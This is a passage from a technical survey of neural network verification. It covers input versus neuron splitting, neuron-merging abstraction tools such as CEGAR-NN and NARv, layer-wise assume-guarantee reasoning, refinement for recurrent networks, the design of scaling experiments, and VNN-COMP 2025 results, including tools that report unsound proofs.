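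The number of inputs that vary within the region is a good first guide to whether to split on inputs or neurons. Splitting on inputs is usually the better first choice when about ten or fewer vary, and splitting on neurons is better when hundreds do. For numbers in between, it is worth trying both on a few queries with a short time limit.

Results on ACAS Xu support the first part of this rule. Every neuron-splitting rule that Swisa and Katz tested left at least 23 of 170 queries undecided after an hour. Hjort and Rezine's DCut, which splits the input region, took less than ten seconds on more than 90% of its ACAS Xu queries. The tools, machines and queries differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

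A verifier can split on both inputs and neurons. DeepSplit scores inputs and neurons on the same scale and splits whichever scores highest. Henriksen and Lomuscio allow input splits only down to a set depth, because a verifier that kept halving inputs might never split all the unstable neurons and would no longer be complete.

Choosing between input and neuron splitting by the number of inputs can still lead to the wrong choice. Hjort and Rezine's two-input network, which computes the larger of x and y, needs only one neuron split, while halving the inputs never completes the proof. An image query with thousands of pixels may suit input splitting if only one pixel varies. The activation function also matters, because splitting a ReLU neuron leaves two straight lines, while splitting a sigmoid neuron leaves two shorter curves that the verifier must still relax.

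The purpose of the run can also matter more than the number of inputs when choosing how to split. Input splitting may be preferable for measuring how much of a domain is safe, even when neuron splitting would decide individual queries faster. As Bunel and colleagues point out, input splitting leaves every piece as a simple box. The volumes of the proved boxes are easy to add up, which gives the certified share of the domain. Neuron splitting produces pieces with slanted sides, whose volumes are much harder to calculate.

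## Verifying a smaller or divided network first

Splitting on inputs or neurons divides the query into cases but leaves the network unchanged. A verifier can also change the network, either by merging neurons to make it smaller or by cutting it between two layers and verifying each part separately. Both changes lose some precision, so the verifier may have to restore detail before a proof succeeds.

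### Merging two neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) introduced CEGAR-NN, a tool that merges neurons. It is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established method for verifying conventional systems. The tool handles properties that require a single output to stay at or below a limit c. Many other properties fit this form after a small change to the network. For example, if output y₂ must not exceed either y₁ or y₃, two extra neurons can compute ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and their sum must not exceed 0.

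The merged network's output must be at least as high as the original's for every input in the region. Then, if the merged network's output never exceeds c, the original's can't either, so proving this bound for the smaller network also proves it for the larger one.

Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give an example with one input x between 20 and 21. The two hidden neurons are ReLU(10x) and ReLU(x), and the output is

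3 ReLU(10x) + 4 ReLU(x) = 34x,

which ranges from 680 to 714. To merge the neurons, CEGAR-NN takes the larger incoming weight, 10, and adds the outgoing weights, 3 + 4 = 7. The new output is

7 ReLU(10x) = 70x,

which ranges from 1,400 to 1,470. It can't be lower than the original output because it equals 3 ReLU(10x) + 4 ReLU(10x). The first term is unchanged, and the second has only grown.

The same argument works in a larger network. ReLU produces the values arriving from the previous layer, so they are never negative. A neuron with the largest incoming weights therefore has a value at least as high as each neuron it replaces. Adding the outgoing weights has the same effect as raising both original neurons to that value. For the first hidden layer, the network's inputs must also be non-negative, which is easy to arrange by shifting the box.

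Unlike a proof, a counterexample found in the merged network may not hold for the original. If the output limit is 1,500, verifying the merged network proves the property for both. If the limit is 800, the input x = 20 violates it in the merged network, where the output is 1,400, but not in the original, where the output is 680. This kind of false alarm is called a spurious counterexample.

### Which neurons can merge

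In the example, raising either neuron raises the output. In a deeper network, a neuron may raise the output through one path and lower it through another, so merging it could make the result unsound. CEGAR-NN therefore replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. The copies keep the neuron's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weights among them, so that each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign and raising the copy moves the output in only one direction. The enlarged network computes the same function as the original.

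The tool then merges copies only if they are in the same layer and have the same properties. If increasing the copies' values would lower the output, the merged neuron takes the smallest incoming weight instead of the largest. Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. For an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers, copying increases the number of hidden neurons from 300 to as many as 1,200, and merging can then reduce it to at most 24.

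### Restoring neurons after a false alarm

After merging, CEGAR-NN repeats these steps:

1. Run a complete verifier on the small network.
2. If the verifier proves the property, stop, because the proof also holds for the original.
3. If it finds a counterexample, run the original network on that input. If the original also violates the property, report the counterexample and stop.
4. Otherwise, separate an original neuron from the merged neuron that represents it, and start again with the slightly larger network.

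In step 4, CEGAR-NN looks for the neuron that merging has distorted most. Suppose three neurons have incoming weights of (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so the merged neuron has weights of (4, −1). On the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the original neurons have values of 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron has a value of 4. For each original neuron, the tool multiplies the error in its value by the largest error in its incoming weights. The products are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 × 0 = 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so the tool separates the neuron with weights (1, −2).

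The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does, because the tool merges neurons only at the start. In the worst case, it restores every neuron and has to verify the enlarged network after wasting time on the smaller ones.

### Faster on most queries, but not always more solved

Elboher and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on ACAS Xu with and without merging, limiting each query to 20 hours. The median times below include only queries that both versions solved.

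| Queries | Solved with merging | Solved without | Median time with merging | Median time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on two safety properties | 58 | 35 | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| 900 on local robustness | 805 | 893 | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

Merging made the typical robustness query hundreds of times faster, but Marabou solved 88 fewer queries with it. If every unsolved query ran to the 20-hour limit, the 95 unsolved with merging took 1,900 hours, compared with 140 hours for the seven unsolved without it. Someone with many similar queries could try each one with merging for a minute, then switch to the ordinary verifier if it remains unsolved.

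On the safety properties, the networks on which the verifier finally settled the queries had an average of 385 neurons, more than the original 310 (counting inputs and outputs). Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. On the robustness queries, the average was 104.

Merging as far as possible was almost always faster than stopping as soon as one of a set of sampled inputs violated the property, although the researchers had expected stopping early to help. Merging as far as possible may need more rounds of refinement, but each round is quick.

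### Freezing neurons

CEGAR-NN makes four copies of every neuron, which adds a lot of work before it saves any. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduced this to two copies in a tool called NARv, because merging two neurons is sound as long as both push the output in the same direction, even if the signs of their outgoing weights differ.

NARv can also freeze a neuron, replacing it with a constant. The constant is the neuron's upper bound over the region if raising the neuron raises the output, and its lower bound if raising the neuron lowers the output. NARv then adds the constant's effect to the biases of the next layer and deletes the neuron. In one small example, merging two neurons raises the output for a particular input from 5 to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7. NARv estimates the loss from merging and from freezing, and chooses the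 option with the smaller loss.

When a tool merges neurons in two neighbouring layers, the resulting weights depend on which merge came first, so the order of undoing these steps also matters. NARv records these dependencies and reverses a step only if no remaining step depends on it.

Liu and colleagues compared NARv with two versions of CEGAR-NN on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each box size, with a one-hour limit. All three used Marabou. One version of CEGAR-NN stopped merging when a sampled input violated the property, and the other merged as far as possible.

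| Box size (δ) | NARv | CEGAR-NN, sampled inputs | CEGAR-NN, full merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 solved, 49.82 s | 892 solved, 629.16 s | 884 solved, 1,373.35 s |
| 0.02 | 881 solved, 88.10 s | 815 solved, 1,184.92 s | 731 solved, 1,980.36 s |
| 0.03 | 893 solved, 105.04 s | 497 solved, 2,331.45 s | 368 solved, 2,835.72 s |
| 0.04 | 886 solved, 169.46 s | 327 solved, 2,742.36 s | 233 solved, 3,034.63 s |

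NARv was much faster at every box size, although one version of CEGAR-NN solved four more queries at the smallest size. NARv's largest average reduction was from 300 hidden neurons to 210, at δ = 0.02. When CEGAR-NN succeeded, the networks it used averaged between 684 and 887 hidden neurons, so on these queries it made the network larger overall.

Liu and colleagues used only two image networks to test the underlying verifiers without merging. One classifies handwritten digits and has two layers of 256 neurons, and the other classifies colour photographs and has six layers of 100. They also tested a second solver, Planet. Each query had a limit of ten hours. The table shows the smallest and largest boxes for each network.

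| Network and box size | Queries | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.02 | 25 | 25 in 60 s | 25 in 100 s | 25 in 366 s | 25 in 119 s |
| Digits, 0.05 | 25 | 7 in 28,465 s | 20 in 8,057 s | 25 in 1,276 s | 25 in 586 s |
| Photographs, 0.001 | 12 | 12 in 8,824 s | 12 in 1,582 s | 1 in 34,642 s | 8 in 12,682 s |
| Photographs, 0.004 | 12 | 0 | 7 in 15,201 s | 0 | 3 in 21,187 s |

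NARv helped most on hard queries and slowed Marabou down on the easiest digit queries. The choice of solver could matter more than merging. On the digit network at 0.05, Planet alone solved more queries than Marabou with NARv, in less than a sixth of the time.

### Tightening the property as well

Cohen and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms with a tool called CEGARETTE, which changes the property along with the network. In their example, the merged network's output is at least 1,400 and the original's is at most 714, so merging raises the output by at least 686 for every input. The limit on the merged network's output can therefore rise by 686, from 800 to 1,486. That output never exceeds 1,470, which is below the new limit, so the original property is proved without refinement.

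Cohen and colleagues compared CEGARETTE with CEGAR-NN on robustness queries. The time limit was two hours for ACAS Xu and three days for three networks that classify digits.

| Network | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Finished by CEGAR-NN | Finished by CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 6 | 300 | 397 | 851 |
| Digits 1 | 5 | 144 | 396 | 576 |
| Digits 2 | 6 | 320 | 230 | 718 |
| Digits 3 | 15 | 224 | 595 | 529 |
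| Total | | | 1,618 | 2,674 |

The CEGARETTE paper attributes the 65% increase to the tighter property, but the gain probably has little to do with merging. CEGARETTE raises the limit from c to c + l − u, where l is the lower bound on the merged network's output and u is the upper bound on the original network's output. The merged output is never below l, so it can stay within the new limit only if u is at most c, and then u already proves the property for the original network. In the example, the original output is at most 714 and the limit is 800, so the verifier could have stopped before merging anything.

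The results fit this explanation. With interval bounds, the loosest that Cohen and colleagues tried, CEGARETTE finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as CEGAR-NN. With symbolic bounds, CEGARETTE finished 851. A better baseline would bound the original network first and merge neurons only if those bounds didn't settle the query.

### Reusing work between rounds

Each time CEGAR-NN restores a neuron, Marabou starts its search over. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, changed Marabou so it could keep some of its earlier results.

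Suppose neurons A and B both raise the output, and CEGAR-NN has merged them into M. While searching the merged network, Marabou proves that no counterexample exists with M on. CEGAR-NN then separates A and B after a false alarm elsewhere in the search. Any input that turns on both A and B also turns on M, because M's value is at least as high as theirs. The merged network's output is also at least as high as the separated network's, so a counterexample with both A and B on would have been a counterexample in the earlier search. Marabou can therefore rule out every case with both neurons on, and once it sets A to on, it can set B to off without another split.

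This shortcut applies only when the two searches have made matching splits in the same layer and in earlier ones. Every neuron in the later layers must also be fixed in the state that favours a higher output. These conditions limit how often Marabou can use the shortcut.

On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a two-hour limit, reusing results reduced timeouts from 125 to 102. Marabou was faster with reuse on 188 queries and slower on 119. The average number of search states fell from 7.2 to 5.6, but the extra bookkeeping took 82 seconds of an average 885-second run. Unlike ordinary merging, this method also requires changes to the verifier's code.

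### Small networks and CPU solvers

All four studies used Marabou, and Liu and colleagues also used Planet. The largest network had 600 hidden neurons. None of the studies compared merging with branch and bound on a GPU, as in α,β-CROWN. Liu and colleagues note that they did not test verifiers based on fast bounds.

The earlier results suggest that the gains would be smaller with such a tool. β-CROWN needed less than a millisecond per branch on a network with more than 3,000 neurons, so removing 90 neurons from an ACAS Xu network would save very little time per case. Merging can also increase the number of cases, because it raises the output and so reduces the margin. In the example with a limit of 800, the original network has a margin of 86, while the merged network exceeds the limit by up to 670.

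DeepSplit reports a time of 31.6 seconds on a digit classifier, while NARv with Marabou averaged between 100 and 8,057 seconds on a network of the same shape. The comparison is rough because the box sizes and machines may differ, but the gap is large enough that a modern bound-based verifier is worth trying before merging.

Merging also adds code that must be correct for the proof to be valid. Elboher, Isac and colleagues address this in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* by dividing the proof in two. One part shows that the small network satisfies the property, and the other shows that the original network therefore satisfies it too.

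### Cutting the network between layers

When a network is too large for a GPU's memory, a verifier can divide it by layers and work on one part at a time. It needs an assumption about the values that pass across the cut, such as an interval for each neuron there. The proof then has two steps:

1. For every input in the region, the earlier layers produce values that satisfy the assumption.
2. For all values that satisfy the assumption, the later layers produce an output that satisfies the property.

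In assume-guarantee reasoning, the proof for the later part of a network assumes what the proof for the earlier part guarantees. Together, the two proofs establish the property for the whole network.

The assumption must cover every value the earlier layers can produce at the cut, but be narrow enough to prove the property for the later layers. Suppose a quick pass shows that one value at the cut is at most 6, but the later layers satisfy the property only if it is at most 5. The verifier can use a separate query to try to prove that the earlier layers keep the value at or below 5. If the value can reach 5.5, that query fails, and the verifier needs a different assumption.

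Intervals at the cut also bring back the dependency problem, because they lose the relationships between neurons. If each interval is already exact, tightening them can't help, and the assumption would have to limit several values jointly.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes CoVeNN, a tool that implements this method as part of the NeuralSAT project. CoVeNN generates a sequence of smaller queries for an existing verifier and repeatedly refines the assumptions to keep them precise enough.

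They divided the network mainly to save memory, arguing that networks are growing faster than GPU memory. They count VGG image classifiers among the small networks that current verifiers can handle. Dividing the layers reduces the memory needed for weights, but each part must still fit in memory alongside the working matrices of bound propagation.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks and 140 properties and report that it verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers. CoVeNN can't have verified more than 140, so the other verifiers proved at most about 20, or one in seven. The ratio therefore comes from networks on which undivided verification usually fails. It doesn't show that dividing a network helps when the whole network already fits in memory, where the relationships lost by dividing it could make the proof harder.

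### Refining recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same layer at every step of a sequence, with the previous step's hidden values as part of the input. A verifier can unroll it into an ordinary network with one layer per step. A longer sequence makes this unrolled network deeper, and loose bounds from early steps carry into all the later ones.

In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) start with linear bounds on the unrolled network. If the proof fails, they restore precision by splitting individual neurons at particular time steps, without merging any. They use SHAP to choose the neurons, estimating how much each one contributes to the score of the correct class. Of the five highest-scoring unstable neurons, their tool splits the earliest first, because tighter bounds there improve the bounds at every later step.

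In an example with a two-step network, the first pass shows that the correct class scores at least 0.18 and its closest rival at most 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting one neuron in the first step creates two cases. In the first case, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and its rival at most 0.19. In the second, the limits are 0.27 and 0.17. The correct class scores higher in both cases, which completes the proof.

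For each of 50 sequences, Lin and Hong increased the allowed change in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary bounds failed, then tried refinement with that same amount of change. The table shows how often refinement succeeded on sequences made from photographs and on sequences made from pen strokes. The pen-stroke figures combine four sequence lengths. Tanh is a smooth activation function, so splitting makes its bounds tighter but not exact.

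| Hidden neurons | Photographs, 8 steps: ReLU | Photographs, 8 steps: tanh | Pen strokes, 30–45 steps: ReLU | Pen strokes, 30–45 steps: tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56% | 70% | 26.5% | 44.5% |
| 32 | 70% | 56% | 34.5% | 20.5% |
| 64 | 64% | 60% | 13% | 10.5% |
| 128 | 50% | 50% | 8.5% | 2% |

A success may mean only that the certified change grew by 0.001. Even so, the gains fell sharply on wide networks with long sequences. With 64 ReLU neurons, the number of photograph sequences recovered fell from 32 at 8 time steps to 12 at 32. The tool allowed at most 31 refinements, and a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the looseness as neurons and time steps increase.

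The same happened with LSTMs, recurrent networks that use gates to control what they remember. With 32 hidden neurons, refinement verified 14 of the 16 one-step sequences that ordinary bounds had failed to verify, but only 8 of the 50 seven-step ones.

Refinement always took longer than computing the ordinary bounds alone, because each split creates two cases and all later steps need new bounds in both. The extra time was consistently greater for tanh than for ReLU. Lin and Hong therefore present refinement as a slower method that certifies more sequences.

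## Testing a claim that a verifier scales

A useful claim that a verifier scales specifies what grows, what stays fixed, and how the share of problems solved and the running time change. The claim that a tool "handles networks with a million neurons" leaves out all of this. It describes one success, on a network that may have been easy to verify for reasons unrelated to its size. To show a trend, researchers have to run the same tool on a series of networks that differ in only one respect.

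### Designing the experiment

Width, depth and input dimension each need their own series of networks, as in the PCAMNIST tests. A width series might use 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 neurons per layer, keeping the depth, inputs and activation function fixed. In a depth series, adding layers of equal width also adds neurons, so it helps to run a second series that divides a fixed number of neurons among more layers.

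Input dimension is the hardest variable to isolate, because a network with more inputs is normally a different network. One solution is to use a single image classifier and let 5, 10, 20 or 40 pixels vary while the others stay fixed. Larger images would also change the size of the region. If each of d pixels can change by up to δ, the distance from an image to a corner of its box is δ√d, so going from 784 to 3,136 pixels doubles that distance at the same δ.

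Every network in a series should have similar accuracy, and the researcher should use the same test inputs and the same δ for all of them. Wider networks may still have smaller margins or a larger proportion of unstable neurons, so both are worth reporting for each size. To separate size from these effects, the researcher can add a control that replaces each hidden neuron with two identical copies and halves the outgoing weights. This doubles the width, but the network computes the same function, so its accuracy and margins can't change. Trained networks rarely contain exact copies, so this control can only supplement the trained series.

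Training starts from random weights, so two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Testing ten networks with ten queries each therefore gives a better estimate of how a verifier performs at that size than testing one network with 100 queries. Even with 100 independent queries, a solved share of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a fall from 55% to 50% may be due to chance.

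The hardware, time limit, memory limit and tool settings should stay the same for every network size. Startup time can hide the growth in verification time on small networks. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues measured startup times from 0.9 seconds for the tool nnenum to 14.2 seconds for NNV. If verifying three networks takes 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds, adding 14.2 seconds of startup gives measured times of 14.3, 15.2 and 24.2 seconds, so a hundredfold increase looks like a rise of about 70%.

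A test of scaling should count proofs and counterexamples separately at each network size. A verifier can often find a counterexample quickly in a network that is far too large for it to prove anything about. If larger networks violate the property more often, the share of problems solved may hold steady while the number of proofs falls to zero.

### How timeouts distort averages

The average time over solved queries can fall as networks grow, because the hardest queries time out and drop out of the average. In a constructed example, a verifier runs ten queries, five easy and five hard, at each of three widths, with a limit of 100 seconds.

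- At width 100, the easy queries take 4 seconds each and the hard ones take 60.
- At width 200, the easy queries take 8 seconds each, one hard query takes 90, and the other four time out.
- At width 400, the easy queries take 16 seconds each and all five hard ones time out.

| Width | Solved share | Mean time, solved queries only | Mean time, timeouts counted as 100 s | Mean time, timeouts counted as 200 s |
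|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 32 s | 32 s | 32 s |
| 200 | 60% | 21.7 s | 53 s | 93 s |
| 400 | 50% | 16 s | 58 s | 108 s |

As the network grows, the mean time over solved queries halves, even though no query gets faster. The penalised average in the last column, which counts each timeout as twice the time limit, more than triples.

The penalty is arbitrary, and a penalised average is not very informative once most queries time out. If every query times out, the average is 200 seconds no matter how long the verifier would have needed. The average also depends on the time limit, so averages from studies with different limits aren't comparable. Reporting the share of queries solved alongside the time avoids most of these problems. The median over all queries is another good choice, since it needs no penalty as long as more than half of them finish.

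It is also common to count a timeout as the time limit itself, as in the fourth column. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) does this with a limit of 3,600 seconds and averages over the queries that at least one tested verifier solved. A verifier that solved none of them therefore has an average of exactly 3,600 seconds. Adding a stronger verifier to such a comparison can raise the averages of all the others, because it adds queries that they failed to solve.

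### Cactus plots and growth curves

A cactus plot shows both the share of queries a tool solved and the time it took. To draw one, a researcher sorts the solved queries from fastest to slowest and plots the time of each against its position in the list. The curve ends at the total number solved, so a tool whose curve extends further to the right solved more queries. A lower curve means faster answers.

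For a scaling test, the plot should have one curve for each network size. In the constructed example, the curve for width 100 is at 4 seconds for the first five queries and at 60 seconds for the next five, where it ends. The curve for width 400 is at 16 seconds for five queries and then ends. The plot also shows roughly how many queries the tool would have solved under any shorter time limit, so one run with a long limit can replace several short ones. It doesn't show which queries a tool solved, so two tools with identical curves may have solved different ones.

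Timing a verifier at a few network sizes can't establish whether its running time grows exponentially or only as a steep polynomial. Suppose one verifier's time grows as the fifth power of the width, while another's doubles with every 20 neurons added to each layer. If both take 1 second at width 100, both take 32 seconds at width 200. At width 400, the first takes about 17 minutes and the second about 9 hours.

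| Neurons per layer | Fifth power | Doubling every 20 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 s | 1 s |
| 150 | 7.6 s | 5.7 s |
| 200 | 32 s | 32 s |
| 400 | 17 minutes | 9.1 hours |
| 800 | 9.1 hours | about 1,090 years |

Up to width 200, the two verifiers' running times differ by at most about a third, which is less than the variation there might be between two trained networks of the same size. The times differ clearly at width 400, but only if the time limit is long enough to measure them. With a ten-minute limit, both verifiers would time out at that width, and the data would still fit either curve. It would then be impossible to tell from the data whether a run at width 800 would take a night or a thousand years.

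### The 2025 competition

The main public comparison of verifiers is an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost. Two of the machines had a GPU, and the third had 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

Anyone could propose a benchmark and set the time limit for each of its queries, as long as the limits totaled no more than six hours. The teams then voted, and the 16 benchmarks that at least half the teams supported formed the regular track. The other nine formed the extended track.

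A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong result, and scored zero for no answer. It earned no extra points for finishing faster within the time limit. If two tools disagreed, the one reporting a counterexample had to produce an input that violated the property. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

The table gives the results for the regular track. The organisers checked counterexamples twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth to allow for rounding differences between machines. The scores, proofs and counterexamples below come from the strict check.

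| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong results, strict | Wrong results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 | 55 | 437 |

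A tool can score higher than another while solving fewer queries, because every benchmark carries the same weight. NNV finished ahead of nnenum with 1,101 queries solved to nnenum's 1,596. One benchmark of control networks has 12 queries and the sentence-classification benchmark safeNLP has 1,080, so if a competing tool solves every query in both, each control query adds 90 times as much to a tool's score as each safeNLP query.

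Even the winner left many queries undecided on the larger image networks. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. They have 17 and 19 convolutional layers and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. Each of the 200 queries had a 100-second time limit.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 190 | 0 | 95.0% |
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
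| NeuralSAT | 87 | 25 | 56.0% |
| PyRAT | 61 | 25 | 43.0% |
| CORA | 0 | 10 | 5.0% |

NNV's 95% is unreliable, for reasons explained below. VGG-16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters, was in the extended track, so it did not affect the regular-track scores.

These rankings may already be out of date. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the next results for presentation at the SAIV symposium in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026. Those results are also worth checking when judging a current tool.

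### Why competition results are not a scaling curve

The share of each benchmark that α,β-CROWN solved in 2025 shows no clear trend with parameter count.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| CORA | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | 180 | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
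| Metaroom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99.0% |
| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |

The Metaroom networks recognise objects in a room as the camera moves. Some have more parameters than the CIFAR-100 networks, but their queries allow only tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The cGAN networks are larger still and have only five inputs. Region size and input dimension therefore vary along with the parameter count, as do architecture and training.

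Time limits also differ between benchmarks for reasons unrelated to network size. The safeNLP queries had 20 seconds each, while some queries on traffic-sign networks had 480. The 200 CIFAR-100 queries would take 5.6 hours if they all ran to their limit, close to the six-hour maximum. To include 400 queries, the proposer would have had to roughly halve the time for each.

Many benchmark proposers also filter their queries. The CIFAR-100 proposers removed those that plain CROWN could prove, which lowers the solved share compared with a random sample of images. The vision transformer proposers also dropped attackable queries. Solved shares on filtered benchmarks like these can't be compared with an unfiltered share on a smaller network.

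The competition's benchmark of lattice networks is closer to a proper series, with 30 random networks at each of eight sizes, but the time limit still determines how many of them the competition includes.

The developers also tune their tools for the competition, and several propose benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 25, one of them with outside collaborators. Proposing a benchmark doesn't guarantee a good result on it, since CORA came fourth on the one its team proposed. But someone who runs a tool with its default settings on a new network may find that it solves a smaller share of problems than it did in the competition.

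Results from different years are also hard to compare, because the benchmarks, limits and rules change. Kaulen and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

### Different verifiers solve different queries

A single ranking also doesn't show how much the tools complement each other. König tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers from earlier verification research, with default settings and a one-hour limit per query. The experiments took about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time. The table covers the ReLU networks without max pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values), where each pixel could change by up to 0.012. There were 2,500 queries on handwritten digits and 2,500 on CIFAR-10 photographs. "Only this tool" counts queries that no other tool in the same hardware group solved.

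| Verifier | Hardware | Digits solved | Only this tool | Photographs solved | Only this tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 16 | 841 | 31 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 18 | 76 | 8 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 20 | 400 | 0 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 26 | 915 | 119 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 23 | 307 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
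| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

Of the five CPU tools, BaBSB solved the fewest digit queries, but it solved 23 that none of the other four did. Of the three GPU tools, α,β-CROWN solved the most digit queries, but each of those was also solved by at least one of the other two. BaDNB solved the fewest digit queries of the three but the most photograph queries. The study compares its findings with those of the 2022 competition. Newer versions of these tools may rank differently.

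Running two verifiers can therefore solve more queries than giving one of them more time. Neurify alone solved 915 photograph queries with up to an hour per query. Neurify and VeriNet together solved 963 with up to half an hour each per query. All five CPU tools together solved 972.

Many of the failures had nothing to do with scaling. On the photograph networks, every CPU verifier stopped with an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 queries, mostly because it didn't support the network's structure. On the digit networks, most of Neurify's failures were on networks whose input format it couldn't read. Larger networks often use more unusual layers, so if a plot of solved share against size combines these errors with timeouts, it can make a verifier appear to scale worse than it does.

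A verifier that runs out of memory on a query may not solve it with more memory. With a 3 GB limit, most of nnenum's failures on digit queries came from running out of memory. Raising the limit to 30 GB barely increased the number solved, because most of those queries timed out instead.

The best tool also depended on the size of the region. On the digit networks, Marabou fell well behind most other CPU tools for small boxes but matched or beat them for large ones. A comparison at a single δ could therefore favor either Marabou or the other tools.

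A fair comparison of CPU and GPU tools has to define equal resources. König used cloud prices to estimate that the GPU machine cost 46.9 times as much per hour as the CPU machine, then cut the GPU tools' time limit by that factor, from an hour to about 77 seconds. The GPU tools were still the most cost-efficient choice in many cases. But over all box sizes, Marabou solved the most digit queries that no other tool could solve. König priced different hardware from that used in the experiments, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

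### Wrong verdicts

A tool that reports properties as proved without proving them can appear to scale very well. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, estimates the output range from sampled inputs, and its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN decided all 1,080 queries, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. SobolBox reported 795 proofs, so their verdicts differ on at least 362 queries. The results table still gives SobolBox a solved share of 93.5%.

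NNV's result on CIFAR-100 has a similar problem. NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples. That makes 219 verdicts for 200 queries, so the two tools contradict each other on at least 19. The strict check penalised neither tool. With the small tolerance, α,β-CROWN received the maximum score on all 16 regular benchmarks, so NNV lost first place on CIFAR-100. If 19 of NNV's 190 proofs were wrong, the penalties would reduce its score from 1,900 points to −1,140.

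One possible cause is NNV's method based on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that generalises from samples. Kaulen and colleagues say the method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. If this method was used here, the share of problems NNV solved isn't comparable with a count of formal proofs.

The penalty for wrong results doesn't fully remove the incentive to guess. A tool that answers "proved" whenever it would otherwise time out gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times in 16. It loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, and other tools are unlikely to catch a wrong "proved" on a benchmark whose designers have removed the queries with easy counterexamples.

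Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. The SAT ReLU benchmark, whose networks are built from logical formulas, has 50 queries with a counterexample and 50 without. Three tools answered all 100 correctly, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers and 10 correct ones.

SoundnessBench tests for false proofs on harder networks, with up to 1.7 million parameters. Its designers, from the α,β-CROWN team, give some queries a hidden counterexample that standard attacks are unlikely to find. Every property in the 2025 version is false, so any reported proof probably indicates a bug. A tool that times out on every query gives no false proofs either, so having none means little unless the tool also finds some of the hidden counterexamples.

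In a scaling experiment, including a few queries with known answers at each network size would show whether a tool becomes less reliable as networks grow. Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Verifying the program that runs

Even a correct proof about a network usually concerns an idealised version that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, and the rounding can change its behaviour.

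*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how rounding affects the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input about three millionths larger gives 0.93749994. Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, which the standard file format for networks doesn't fully specify.

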